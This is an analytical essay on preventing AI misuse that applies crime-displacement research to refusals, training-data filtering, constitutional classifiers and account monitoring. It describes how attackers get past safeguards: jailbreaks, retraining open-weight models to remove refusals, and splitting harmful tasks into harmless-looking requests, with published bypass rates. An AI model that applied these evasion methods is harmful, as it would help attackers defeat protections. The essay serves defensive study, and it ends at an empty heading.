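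Other reviewers are less sure how complete the switch was. In a 2006 review summarised by CrimeSolutions, a US government database of research on crime programmes, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley also found more attacks of other kinds after airport security increased, but no statistically significant change in hijackings and other attacks combined. That result is consistent with full displacement, but also with a modest reduction in terrorism that the data were too sparse to show. Public Safety Canada notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, so much of the argument rests on this one well-studied case.

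Still, it makes sense that terrorists switched to other crimes and motorcycle thieves did not. An organisation that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can get them by kidnapping as well as by hijacking. It also has the members, money and time to prepare a new kind of attack. A teenager who would steal a motorcycle to get home lacks those resources and can take the bus instead.

### How often crime moves

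Single cases can support either side, so it helps to look at many. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, which means changing the immediate setting to make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. They looked for displacement and its opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime falls among people or places that the measure did not cover. This can happen when offenders overestimate how much a measure covers or decide that offending is no longer worth the effort. The figures below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

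| What might change | Number of checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is a share of checks, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the protected area with its surroundings, the amount of crime displaced to nearby places tended to be smaller than the original reduction, which left a net benefit on average.

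These numbers are good evidence that crime does not always move, but they are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the results should serve only as a general guide. Nearly half of the checks concerned movement to another place. For AI misuse, it matters more whether people change their method, and only 49 checks covered that. Offenders may also move to places or crimes that the evaluators cannot see, and the center gives internet fraud as an example of a crime that is hard to detect.

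### Attackers who will not give up

People who seem determined are often less so than they appear, which is one reply to the common objection that safeguards only inconvenience honest people because determined attackers always find a way. Mayhew and colleagues point to suicide in Birmingham, where deaths from domestic gas fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970 after suppliers made the gas much less toxic. The city's overall suicide rate fell by 45% between 1963 and 1969. Some people may have tried other methods and survived because hospital care had improved. But most of the people saved by the change did not go on to die by another method, even though few acts seem more strongly motivated than suicide.

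That reply does not cover everyone. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals, and people who offend for money or to feed an addiction, to be the most likely to go elsewhere when something blocks them. That group includes professional fraud gangs, and the terrorists in Enders and Sandler's data evidently kept going too. For people like these, the better reply is that going elsewhere has drawbacks for them.

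Even highly motivated offenders lose time when an obstacle blocks them, because they have to look for new opportunities or learn new techniques. They commit fewer crimes while they do. If a gang spends one month in every four rebuilding after a ban, it loses a quarter of its working year. Defenders can use the delay, for instance to warn likely victims.

Offenders who switch also usually end up with a worse option, because they tend to start with the one that suits them best. London's thieves ended up with older and less valuable cars, and the imaginary gang above with worse letters. But an attack that suits the attacker less can still be worse for the victims, as the metal detector example suggests.

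The third difficulty in switching is keeping the plan secret. Burglars prefer streets they know, partly because they know how to get in and out quickly, and unfamiliar places are riskier. Someone who has to change AI tools may likewise need to open a new account, find a new supplier or ask strangers for advice, and any of these steps could alert someone to the plan. This is the least certain of the three difficulties, because none of the crime studies measured it for software, and a person who already has a second tool installed may not have to contact anyone.

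The effect of these obstacles depends on how much expense, delay and difficulty the attacker can bear. The gang with an expected gain of $11,000 gives up if switching costs more than that. A state intelligence service can afford many times that amount, so such obstacles may slow it without changing its decision. A lone attacker with few skills might well give up if faced with a delay of some months or the need to learn a new technique.

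### How far the comparison with software holds

Several of the reasons why displacement is limited depend on the crime being physical, as burglary and hijacking are. A burglar who moves to another town has to travel there and learn the streets. The chikungunya platform needed only code that passed the request to a different company's model. Where switching is that easy, displacement is probably more common than the 22% that Guerette and Bowers found for changes of method.

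Copying also weakens the finding that obstacles mainly stop beginners. A teenager in 1973 who could not break a steering lock gained little from a professional's ability to do it. But if a skilled person finds a way round an AI safeguard and writes it down or turns it into a program, thousands of unskilled people can use it. The safeguard then has to withstand the most skilled attacker who is willing to share, at least until the provider finds and fixes the weakness.

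Unprotected cars also become scarcer over time in a way that downloaded AI models do not. Mayhew and colleagues expected casual car theft to fall eventually as old cars without locks wore out. Thieves took about 1 in 32 of London's unprotected cars in 1973. To keep the total the same in 1980, when an estimated 81% of cars would have locks, they would have had to take 1 in 13 of the rest, and the researchers doubted that owners and insurers would tolerate that. Webb later found that the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales did not fall during the 1980s, although it rose only slightly. A downloaded model does not wear out, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others, though it may become less useful as defences improve.

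Other parts of the comparison hold up better. The formula applies whatever tool the offender uses, and so does the lesson from Britain that protecting only some of the equally good options mostly helps the owners of the protected ones. Few of the operations in Anthropic's report consisted of software alone. The dating-app studio needed real people for its video calls and a way to take payments, neither of which it could copy from a file. At those steps, an offender who meets an obstacle has to find, persuade or pay somebody else, much as a burglar or a car thief would.

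## Is it better to step in early or late?

A chatbot's refusal can stop a fraud gang before it sends any letters, but it also stops honest businesses that want help with a payment reminder. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *misuse-use trade-off*, because nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI hinders good ones too. A bookkeeper who phones the supplier before paying acts much later and inconveniences almost nobody.

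The effects spread beyond the people directly involved. If academics lose access to leading models because somebody might misuse them, society learns less about how those models fail. But stopping misuse can make a technology more useful to everyone. Researchers at Microsoft and Google once estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

### Harm prevented and benefit lost

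Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging a safeguard by multiplying two ratios. Call the result its score:

score = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The total harm is the number of misuses times the average harm of each, and the total benefit is the number of legitimate uses times the average benefit of each. Both averages include effects on other people. At a value ratio of 1, the harm cancels the benefit.

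The *targetedness ratio* measures how well the safeguard limits misuse without limiting legitimate use. It also has two parts. The first is the share of misuses the safeguard catches (its true positive rate) divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake (its false positive rate). The second is the average effect on a misuse it catches divided by the average effect on a legitimate use it catches. This second part is 1 if the safeguard completely blocks everything it catches.

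The paper also defines targetedness in words, as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse, which is the inverse of its equation. The equation is the better version to use, because elsewhere in the paper Anderljung and Hazell treat a high targetedness ratio as good.

Suppose there is one misuse of a model for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 1/10,000 × 1,000, or 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 90, so its score is 0.1 × 90, or 9. A ban on a whole topic that blocks 90% of misuses and 30% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 3 and a score of 0.3. If the targetedness ratio were inverted, the ban would score higher than the filter.

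The score is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost. If we count the good done by one use as one unit, the 10,000 uses do 10,000 units of good and the misuse does 1,000 units of harm. The filter prevents 900 units of harm and loses 100 units of benefit, while the ban prevents the same harm but loses 3,000 units of benefit. A safeguard that scores above 1 is therefore worth having, before counting the money it takes to run. Displacement lowers the score. If half the people the filter blocks do the same harm with another tool, the filter prevents half as much harm and its score falls from 9 to 4.5.

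Even the good filter is wrong about nearly everyone it flags. For every million legitimate uses there are 100 misuses, and the filter flags 90 of those misuses along with 10,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. Honest requests are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. A flag may justify refusing one request, since a refusal does an honest person little harm, but it is very weak evidence for closing an account. If each false alarm harmed the user as much as losing 20 ordinary uses, the filter's score would fall from 9 to 0.45.

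The score is less useful for choosing between two safeguards that are both worth having, because it measures efficiency rather than total harm prevented. Suppose each misuse does a million times as much harm as one use does good, and a stricter ban would stop 99% of misuses.

| Harm of one misuse | Safeguard | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Filter (stops 90% of misuses, 1% of uses) | 900 | 100 | 9 |
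| 1,000 | Ban (90%, 30%) | 900 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Filter (90%, 1%) | 900,000 | 100 | 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Stricter ban (99%, 30%) | 990,000 | 3,000 | 330 |

In the last two rows, the filter has a much higher score, but the ban prevents 90,000 more units of harm and loses only 2,900 more units of benefit, so the ban is the better of the two. A blunt measure can make sense against catastrophic misuse even when a more precise one is available.

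All these numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Anderljung and Hazell list measuring the trade-off as a task for future research. The formula still helps identify where people disagree. For instance, two people who accept it may reach opposite conclusions about a filter because one thinks misuse is ten times as common as the other does.

### Why later safeguards usually aim better

Stepping in early means acting on less information. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The person could be a thief or a security professional whom the network's owner hired to find its weaknesses, and the wording would be the same. Somebody who steps in later can see what else the person produced and what they did with it. Early rules also tend to cover whole classes of use. A rule against any text about violence would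 stop some threats, but also a novelist working on a murder scene.

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, applies the same reasoning to export limits on advanced chips, which come even earlier. These limits hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons, because a chip maker cannot know what buyers will compute. The guide says early restrictions suit harms that someone can recognise without knowing the context, but such harms are rare.

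Late safeguards also have drawbacks. Somebody has to monitor and judge individual uses, and the organisations that could do this may lack the money or the motive. Victims are also the first to suffer from the delay. They may then have to seek compensation through slow and expensive courts, and many will not be able to afford a lawyer.

For these reasons Anderljung and Hazell prefer late safeguards where they work. They support restricting what people can get hold of, whether that is an AI model or a chemical, when some or all of three conditions hold:

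- **The harm is large.** It may be large compared with the benefit, as with DeepNude, a program made to remove the clothes from pictures of people. A ban on that loses almost nothing of value. It may also be large in absolute terms, as with a drug-discovery program that can design poisons, and then it is worth paying for a carefully aimed restriction.
- **Later safeguards do not work well enough.** Missile defences are unreliable protection against nuclear weapons and may make confrontation more likely, and threats of retaliation can escalate. Governments therefore try to keep other countries from getting the weapons at all.
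- **The restriction can spare legitimate users.** A provider can look for customers who produce suspicious material again and again, for example, and leave everyone else alone.

The conditions match the formula fairly closely. Large harm raises the value ratio, and sparing legitimate users raises the targetedness ratio. The condition about later safeguards affects how much harm to count, since an early safeguard adds protection only against harm that the later ones would have missed.

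Early restrictions are common outside AI. Consumer drones come with virtual boundaries that make them stop and hover before they enter places like airports, and an international treaty restricts chemicals that people could turn into weapons. Both restrictions can be fairly narrow, because airports have known locations and most people have no use for the last ingredient of a nerve agent. A language model's abilities are harder to restrict this narrowly.

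### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Anderljung and Hazell. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, because whether an answer is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have.

The gang's false payment reminder, for instance, can read exactly like an honest one. The damage may come from an attachment, which the gang doesn't need to show the model. A model that could never write a phishing email would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information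 did.

This complaint differs from the common one about *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. Developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but they have nothing to fix when a fraudster asks for a polite payment reminder, because that request doesn't break any rule.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against giving a model more context so that it can judge people's intentions. The model would need a great deal of their personal information, which would give thieves something new to steal and violate the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs. They add that an attack may consist of many innocent-looking tasks, and that only the attacker's own software contains the plan that connects them.

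AI agents have weakened this part of the argument somewhat. An agent that researches a target, writes the phishing email and then uses the stolen password can see most of the plan, unlike a chatbot asked only for the email. But the attacker still decides what to show the agent, and can split the work into small pieces, as the Iranian malware developer did.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse images are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether someone consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off that many developers choose, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

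With that correction, a model can lack the context it needs and still be a sensible place for a safeguard, as long as the legitimate uses given up are worth little compared with the harm. The argument about context therefore shows that safeguards in the model will be imprecise. To show that they are a mistake, one also needs to know how the value of those lost uses compares with the harm.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thinks that finding the best place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other do not help. It also matters whether the model is hosted or open. Eric Rescorla's draft *AI Security Policy* (2026) rates safeguards in hosted models as modestly effective but recommends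 concentrating on the downstream effects of open models.

Part of the dispute is about words, because "outside the model" does not always mean "late". Narayanan and Kapoor favour having providers review whole accounts after the fact. They consider this much easier than judging single requests, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an analyst can wait to see whether an attack follows. Such a review happens outside the model but may still come before any harm. A supplier's check on orders for dangerous biological material can also do so. Anderljung and Hazell recommend this check, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two pairs classify it differently. Anderljung and Hazell count it as a restriction on capabilities, the earliest stage of their chain, because the attacker needs the material before attacking. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as downstream because it comes after the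 model.

### A false invoice and a virus

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing and pathogens to make the same point, so the two cases are a good test of O'Keefe's reply.

Phishing supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for stepping in late. Honest business emails are extremely common, and a filter in the model would have to block many of them to stop the fraudulent ones. Defenders have more evidence once scammers send the email. A mail filter can check whether the sender's address imitates one in the recipient's contacts, and a browser can block the fake website that a link leads to. A fraud that gets through may be very expensive for the victim, but defenders can use it to improve the filter.

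Anderljung and Hazell agree that the most effective protection against spear phishing may come after the email has been sent. They also note that a mail filter does not need to work out whether AI wrote the email. This is an advantage, because a tool that OpenAI released in 2023 to detect AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The tool was less than three times as likely to flag AI text as human text, even though it acted late. Detecting AI text is also a poor way to identify phishing, since many honest people write their emails with AI.

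The argument about context also applies to pathogens, but it doesn't rule out a useful filter. Most of the questions a would-be attacker would ask are about ordinary biology, and the chikungunya application showed how hard it is to tell harmful purposes from legitimate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering for anyone to be sure that it could not help a bioterrorist. Even without that certainty, a filter that stopped half of such attackers would be very valuable. Because one attack might kill a great many people, the filter could be worth having even if it turned away many honest biologists.

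There are also fewer good opportunities to act later. As LawAI points out, prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible. After someone releases a virus, treatments and quarantine can reduce deaths, but they can't bring back the people who have died, and punishment may not deter the attacker. This case clearly meets two of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, because the harm is large and later safeguards are not enough.

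The main uncertainty is how much a model helps an attacker. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting the raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. If a model offers only what a library does, restricting it would hinder honest biologists and improve safety very little. If it can also help a beginner work out why their cells keep dying, it makes one of those hard parts easier. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an OpenAI study from that time for comparing a chatbot with the internet without testing whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, ingredients and equipment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

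It may also be possible to target an early restriction more narrowly. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering programs that design molecules only through a provider's service, with a filter that withholds compounds above a certain toxicity. Researchers who need those compounds, perhaps to develop an antidote, could apply for approval. They still think controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, also seems to accept that filters are not enough. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) emphasises the need for society-wide measures to complement technical ones.

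Kapoor and Narayanan have moved a little closer to this position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they write that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They object to relying on it because it is a single barrier and open-weight models are only months behind. They would rather strengthen many defences across society, including hospitals' computer security and checks on orders for biological material. They admit that this takes laws, money and cooperation between many organisations, and that the US government is not known for doing such work well. This is a serious practical problem for late safeguards, because no single organisation can protect every hospital, whereas a company can add a filter to its own model alone.

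O'Keefe therefore seems right that the best place varies. A filter in the model adds little protection against phishing beyond what mail filters and careful bookkeepers can provide. The checks on materials are probably the better safeguard against pathogens, but restricting the model as well is reasonable because each attack this prevents would do so much harm.

### What a second safeguard adds

Defenders can use early and late safeguards together, which is called *defence in depth*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up.

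If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this to ten such safeguards, which together would miss one attack in ten billion. They also point out that if all ten fail in exactly the same cases, they miss 10%, the same as one safeguard would. Their paper is about keeping AI systems themselves from misbehaving, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse.

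The share of attacks that two safeguards both miss is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of *those* that the second misses. If the first misses 10% of attacks, and a disguise that gets past it also gets past the second nine times out of ten, the two together miss 9%. Real safeguards vary widely in how much the attacks they miss overlap. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on dangerous actions by AI agents. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, while one of those judges and a simple rule-based filter together missed 1.3%.

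The same thing probably happens with fraud. A model that can refuse and a classifier that checks its answers both rely on the text of the conversation, so a well-disguised request is likely to get past both. A bank sees the account that receives the money and may catch the gang however good the letter was. A mediocre safeguard that uses different information can therefore add more protection than an excellent one that doesn't. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second filter that misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, reduces the share of attacks that get through to 5%. Adding instead a bank check that misses 30%, independently of the filter, reduces it to 3%.

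Putting safeguards far apart does not make them fully independent, though, because the same attacker has to get past all of them and some attackers are better at every step. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who gets past any given safeguard 55% of the time, and the rest are beginners who get past it 5% of the time. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall. Two of them miss about 3.3%, more than three times the 1% expected if they were independent, and about 93% of the attackers who get past both are experts. Adding safeguards of this kind works well against beginners but much less reliably against a state intelligence service.

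Each safeguard also adds false alarms. The filter that scored 9 prevented 900 of the 1,000 units of harm but lost 100 of the 10,000 units of benefit. A second, equally good and fully independent filter would prevent 90 of the remaining 100 units of harm, but it would also block 1% of the remaining legitimate uses, losing another 99 units of benefit. It would score about 0.9, so it is not quite worth adding. A late check that stopped the same share of the remaining misuses but blocked only one legitimate use in a thousand would score about 9. If a misuse did a million units of harm, as an attack with a pathogen might, even the second filter would prevent 90,000 units of harm for the same 99 units of lost benefit.

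## How much can be stopped inside the model and its service?

An AI company can act against misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers on requests and answers, and monitoring what each user does over time. Data filtering and refusal training shape the model's weights, so their effects carry over to downloaded copies. Classifiers and monitoring run on the provider's computers, so they protect only hosted models.

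### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model learns most of its facts from the text it is trained on. If nothing in that text explains how to make a virus deadlier, the model should have trouble explaining it too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

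The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms from a list, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. A small classifier can then read the remaining documents and pick out the dangerous ones. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

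In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. For the final phase of training, using the classifier reduced the share of documents dropped from 9.4% to 5%.

The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the missing material. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

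O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They think good training text may be harder to get. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. A state weapons programme could pay that or use its own scientists, but a lone attacker probably could not.

Filtered models could still use information supplied to them, and did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage can also read it without a model. That is less reassuring if the person needs help understanding it.

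Filtering also withholds knowledge from honest virologists. The provider of a hosted model could restore their access by letting the model consult a database of the filtered material when it serves trusted users.

Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works less well for general behaviour, and researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards. Filtering does almost nothing against a fraud gang, because a model learns to write false and honest payment reminders from the same text.

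### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training happens after a model has learned from the main collection of text. Developers show it dangerous requests with the refusals they want. People or other models also rate its answers. Developers then train a second program to predict these ratings, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If this succeeds, the model also refuses similar requests that were not among the examples.

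A model that refuses harmful requests may refuse harmless ones too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers on the same subjects. Without the second number, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so we can learn little from it about ambiguous requests, where honest users probably meet most of the mistaken refusals.

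Refusal training has a poor record against people who persist. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford writes that OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4 and cut rule-breaking answers by 82%, but users jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release. Newer models can be just as weak. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A published jailbreak for the previous version still worked on it unchanged.

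Refusal training mostly suppresses an ability without removing it from the weights, so further training can bring it out again. Clifford cites a study that undid the refusal training of several open-weight Llama models for under $200.

Refusals therefore mainly stop people who ask openly and give up easily, who may include some lone attackers. A fraud gang rarely needs to ask for anything that sounds forbidden, and a state security service can retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing.

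### Limits on ability as a separate goal

Companies usually train models to refuse harmful requests as part of *alignment*, the work of getting a model to follow people's intentions and values. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that *capability control* should be a separate goal, with hard limits on what a model can be made to do, even by someone trying to get round them.

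Their main argument is that acting on good values depends on context. A helpful and decent model should discuss poisons with a medical student but not with a murderer, so the murderer has a reason to pose as a student. A hard limit applies whatever reason the user gives, so under their proposal nobody gets detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier. The chikungunya application supports this argument, because Claude could not have determined the scientists' intent from good values alone.

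Separating the goals also affects where a company puts its effort. A company that sees refusals as one more value to teach will probably concentrate on training. One that wants to prevent anyone from obtaining a certain ability has reason to filter the data before training and to put classifiers around the finished model, because classifiers can still work after someone has fooled the model. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that these limits cause most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment.

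A limit that ignores context stops vaccine researchers as well as attackers, so hard limits make most sense for the few abilities that could help someone kill many people and that few people need. Siddiqui and colleagues also accept that a model may infer harmful facts from harmless ones.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic puts a limit of this kind around its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first version. The team first wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals but not help with obtaining restricted ones. A model without refusal training then wrote examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. The team used software to translate, reword and disguise the examples to make them more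 varied, and trained two classifiers on the results.

One classifier checks the user's request. The other rescores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

The classifiers are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. A beginner making a weapon would need reliable answers about many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of limited use.

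Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A more practical version blocked over 95% of a set of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later reported that outsiders had found one universal jailbreak through a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses.

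The first version checked requests and answers separately, which let some disguised exchanges through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks them together. It starts with a *probe*, a simple formula that scores how harmful the exchange looks, using numbers the model computes while answering. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces those numbers anyway.

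If the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they catch more together than two similar classifiers do.

The researchers tested four designs. In the table, "serious gap" means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

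| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious gaps found | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

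The cost saving is large and clear, but it is less certain that the last design is safer than the third. Even if both designs had the same rate of gaps, and attempts were independent, testers would have about a 48% chance of finding no more than one gap in 198,000 attempts on the last design. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed a lot of work and automated tools.

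Honest users are now refused only once in 2,000 requests on average. The rate is probably higher for scientists, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they most hinder a lone attacker who lacks expertise. They can also hinder a state's scientists, as they did with the chikungunya application, but those scientists could turn to a competitor's model. They would have little effect on a fraud gang.

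### What persistent testers still find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding them takes much longer than it used to. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

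Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The time also varies by subject, with biological misuse taking about 5 hours and other harmful content about 10 minutes. Davies attributes the gains to the work companies put in, because a model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

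That would explain the large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at more than $14,000 if one exists. However, they held back some attacks and assumed the attacker would make little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

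Other testers had already found gaps in models from the two stronger companies. According to CybersecAsia, Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours. Anthropic says its updated classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and OpenAI added detection systems to GPT-5.6.

The newest results again show progress, but even the strongest model listed was sometimes broken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the weakest model listed.

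In Gray Swan's separate test on biological weapons, attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries, though one success is still far from a universal jailbreak.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a test closer to the situation of a lone attacker. In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, secretly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks on people or the electrical grid. All four services reacted, for example by refusing or suspending an account. But the investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible plan from each service in under 12 hours.

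The information was not new, but GAO says the services put it together in hours rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken. That suggests a model can help even when every fact it uses is public. The tests did not show whether a beginner could have carried out the plans.

### Watching one user over many requests

A person can also split harmful work into requests that each look harmless, as the Iranian malware developer did. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT questions that many people ask for ordinary reasons, such as how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

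Brown and colleagues prepared 50 hard biology questions that well-guarded models refuse. GPT-5 got 1.3% of them right when asked directly. When the researchers split the work into harmless-looking requests, they got about 51% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers were lucky guesses, but the increase is still large.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Brown and colleagues want providers to judge a user's requests together, which they call a *stateful* defence. To see why this can work, suppose a warning sign appears in 1% of an ordinary user's requests and in 10% of a misuser's. A single sign is weak evidence of misuse. But if the provider investigates anyone who shows the sign in at least eight of 100 requests, it would catch about 79% of misusers and wrongly investigate only about 8 in every million ordinary users.

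This calculation wrongly assumes that all honest users are alike. A virologist's requests might show the sign 10% of the time too, in which case the provider would investigate 79% of virologists. The calculation also assumes that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. If a misuser splits the 100 requests equally among 20 accounts, each account makes only five and can't reach eight signs, which is one reason for identity checks.

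Clifford describes how a provider can respond in steps, first with a warning, then with reduced access and finally with a ban. The main drawback for honest users is a loss of privacy, because the provider has to keep and examine their conversations. It can limit the intrusion by having software report general patterns, so staff don't need to read individual chats.

Monitoring is the only one of the four safeguards that can seriously hinder a fraud gang. The gang's letters look normal, but it needs thousands of them, and that volume is hard to hide in one account. A lone attacker leaves fewer traces, although weeks of laboratory questions may still form a pattern. A state security service can use many identities, work slowly and do the most revealing parts of the work on its own computers.

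### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

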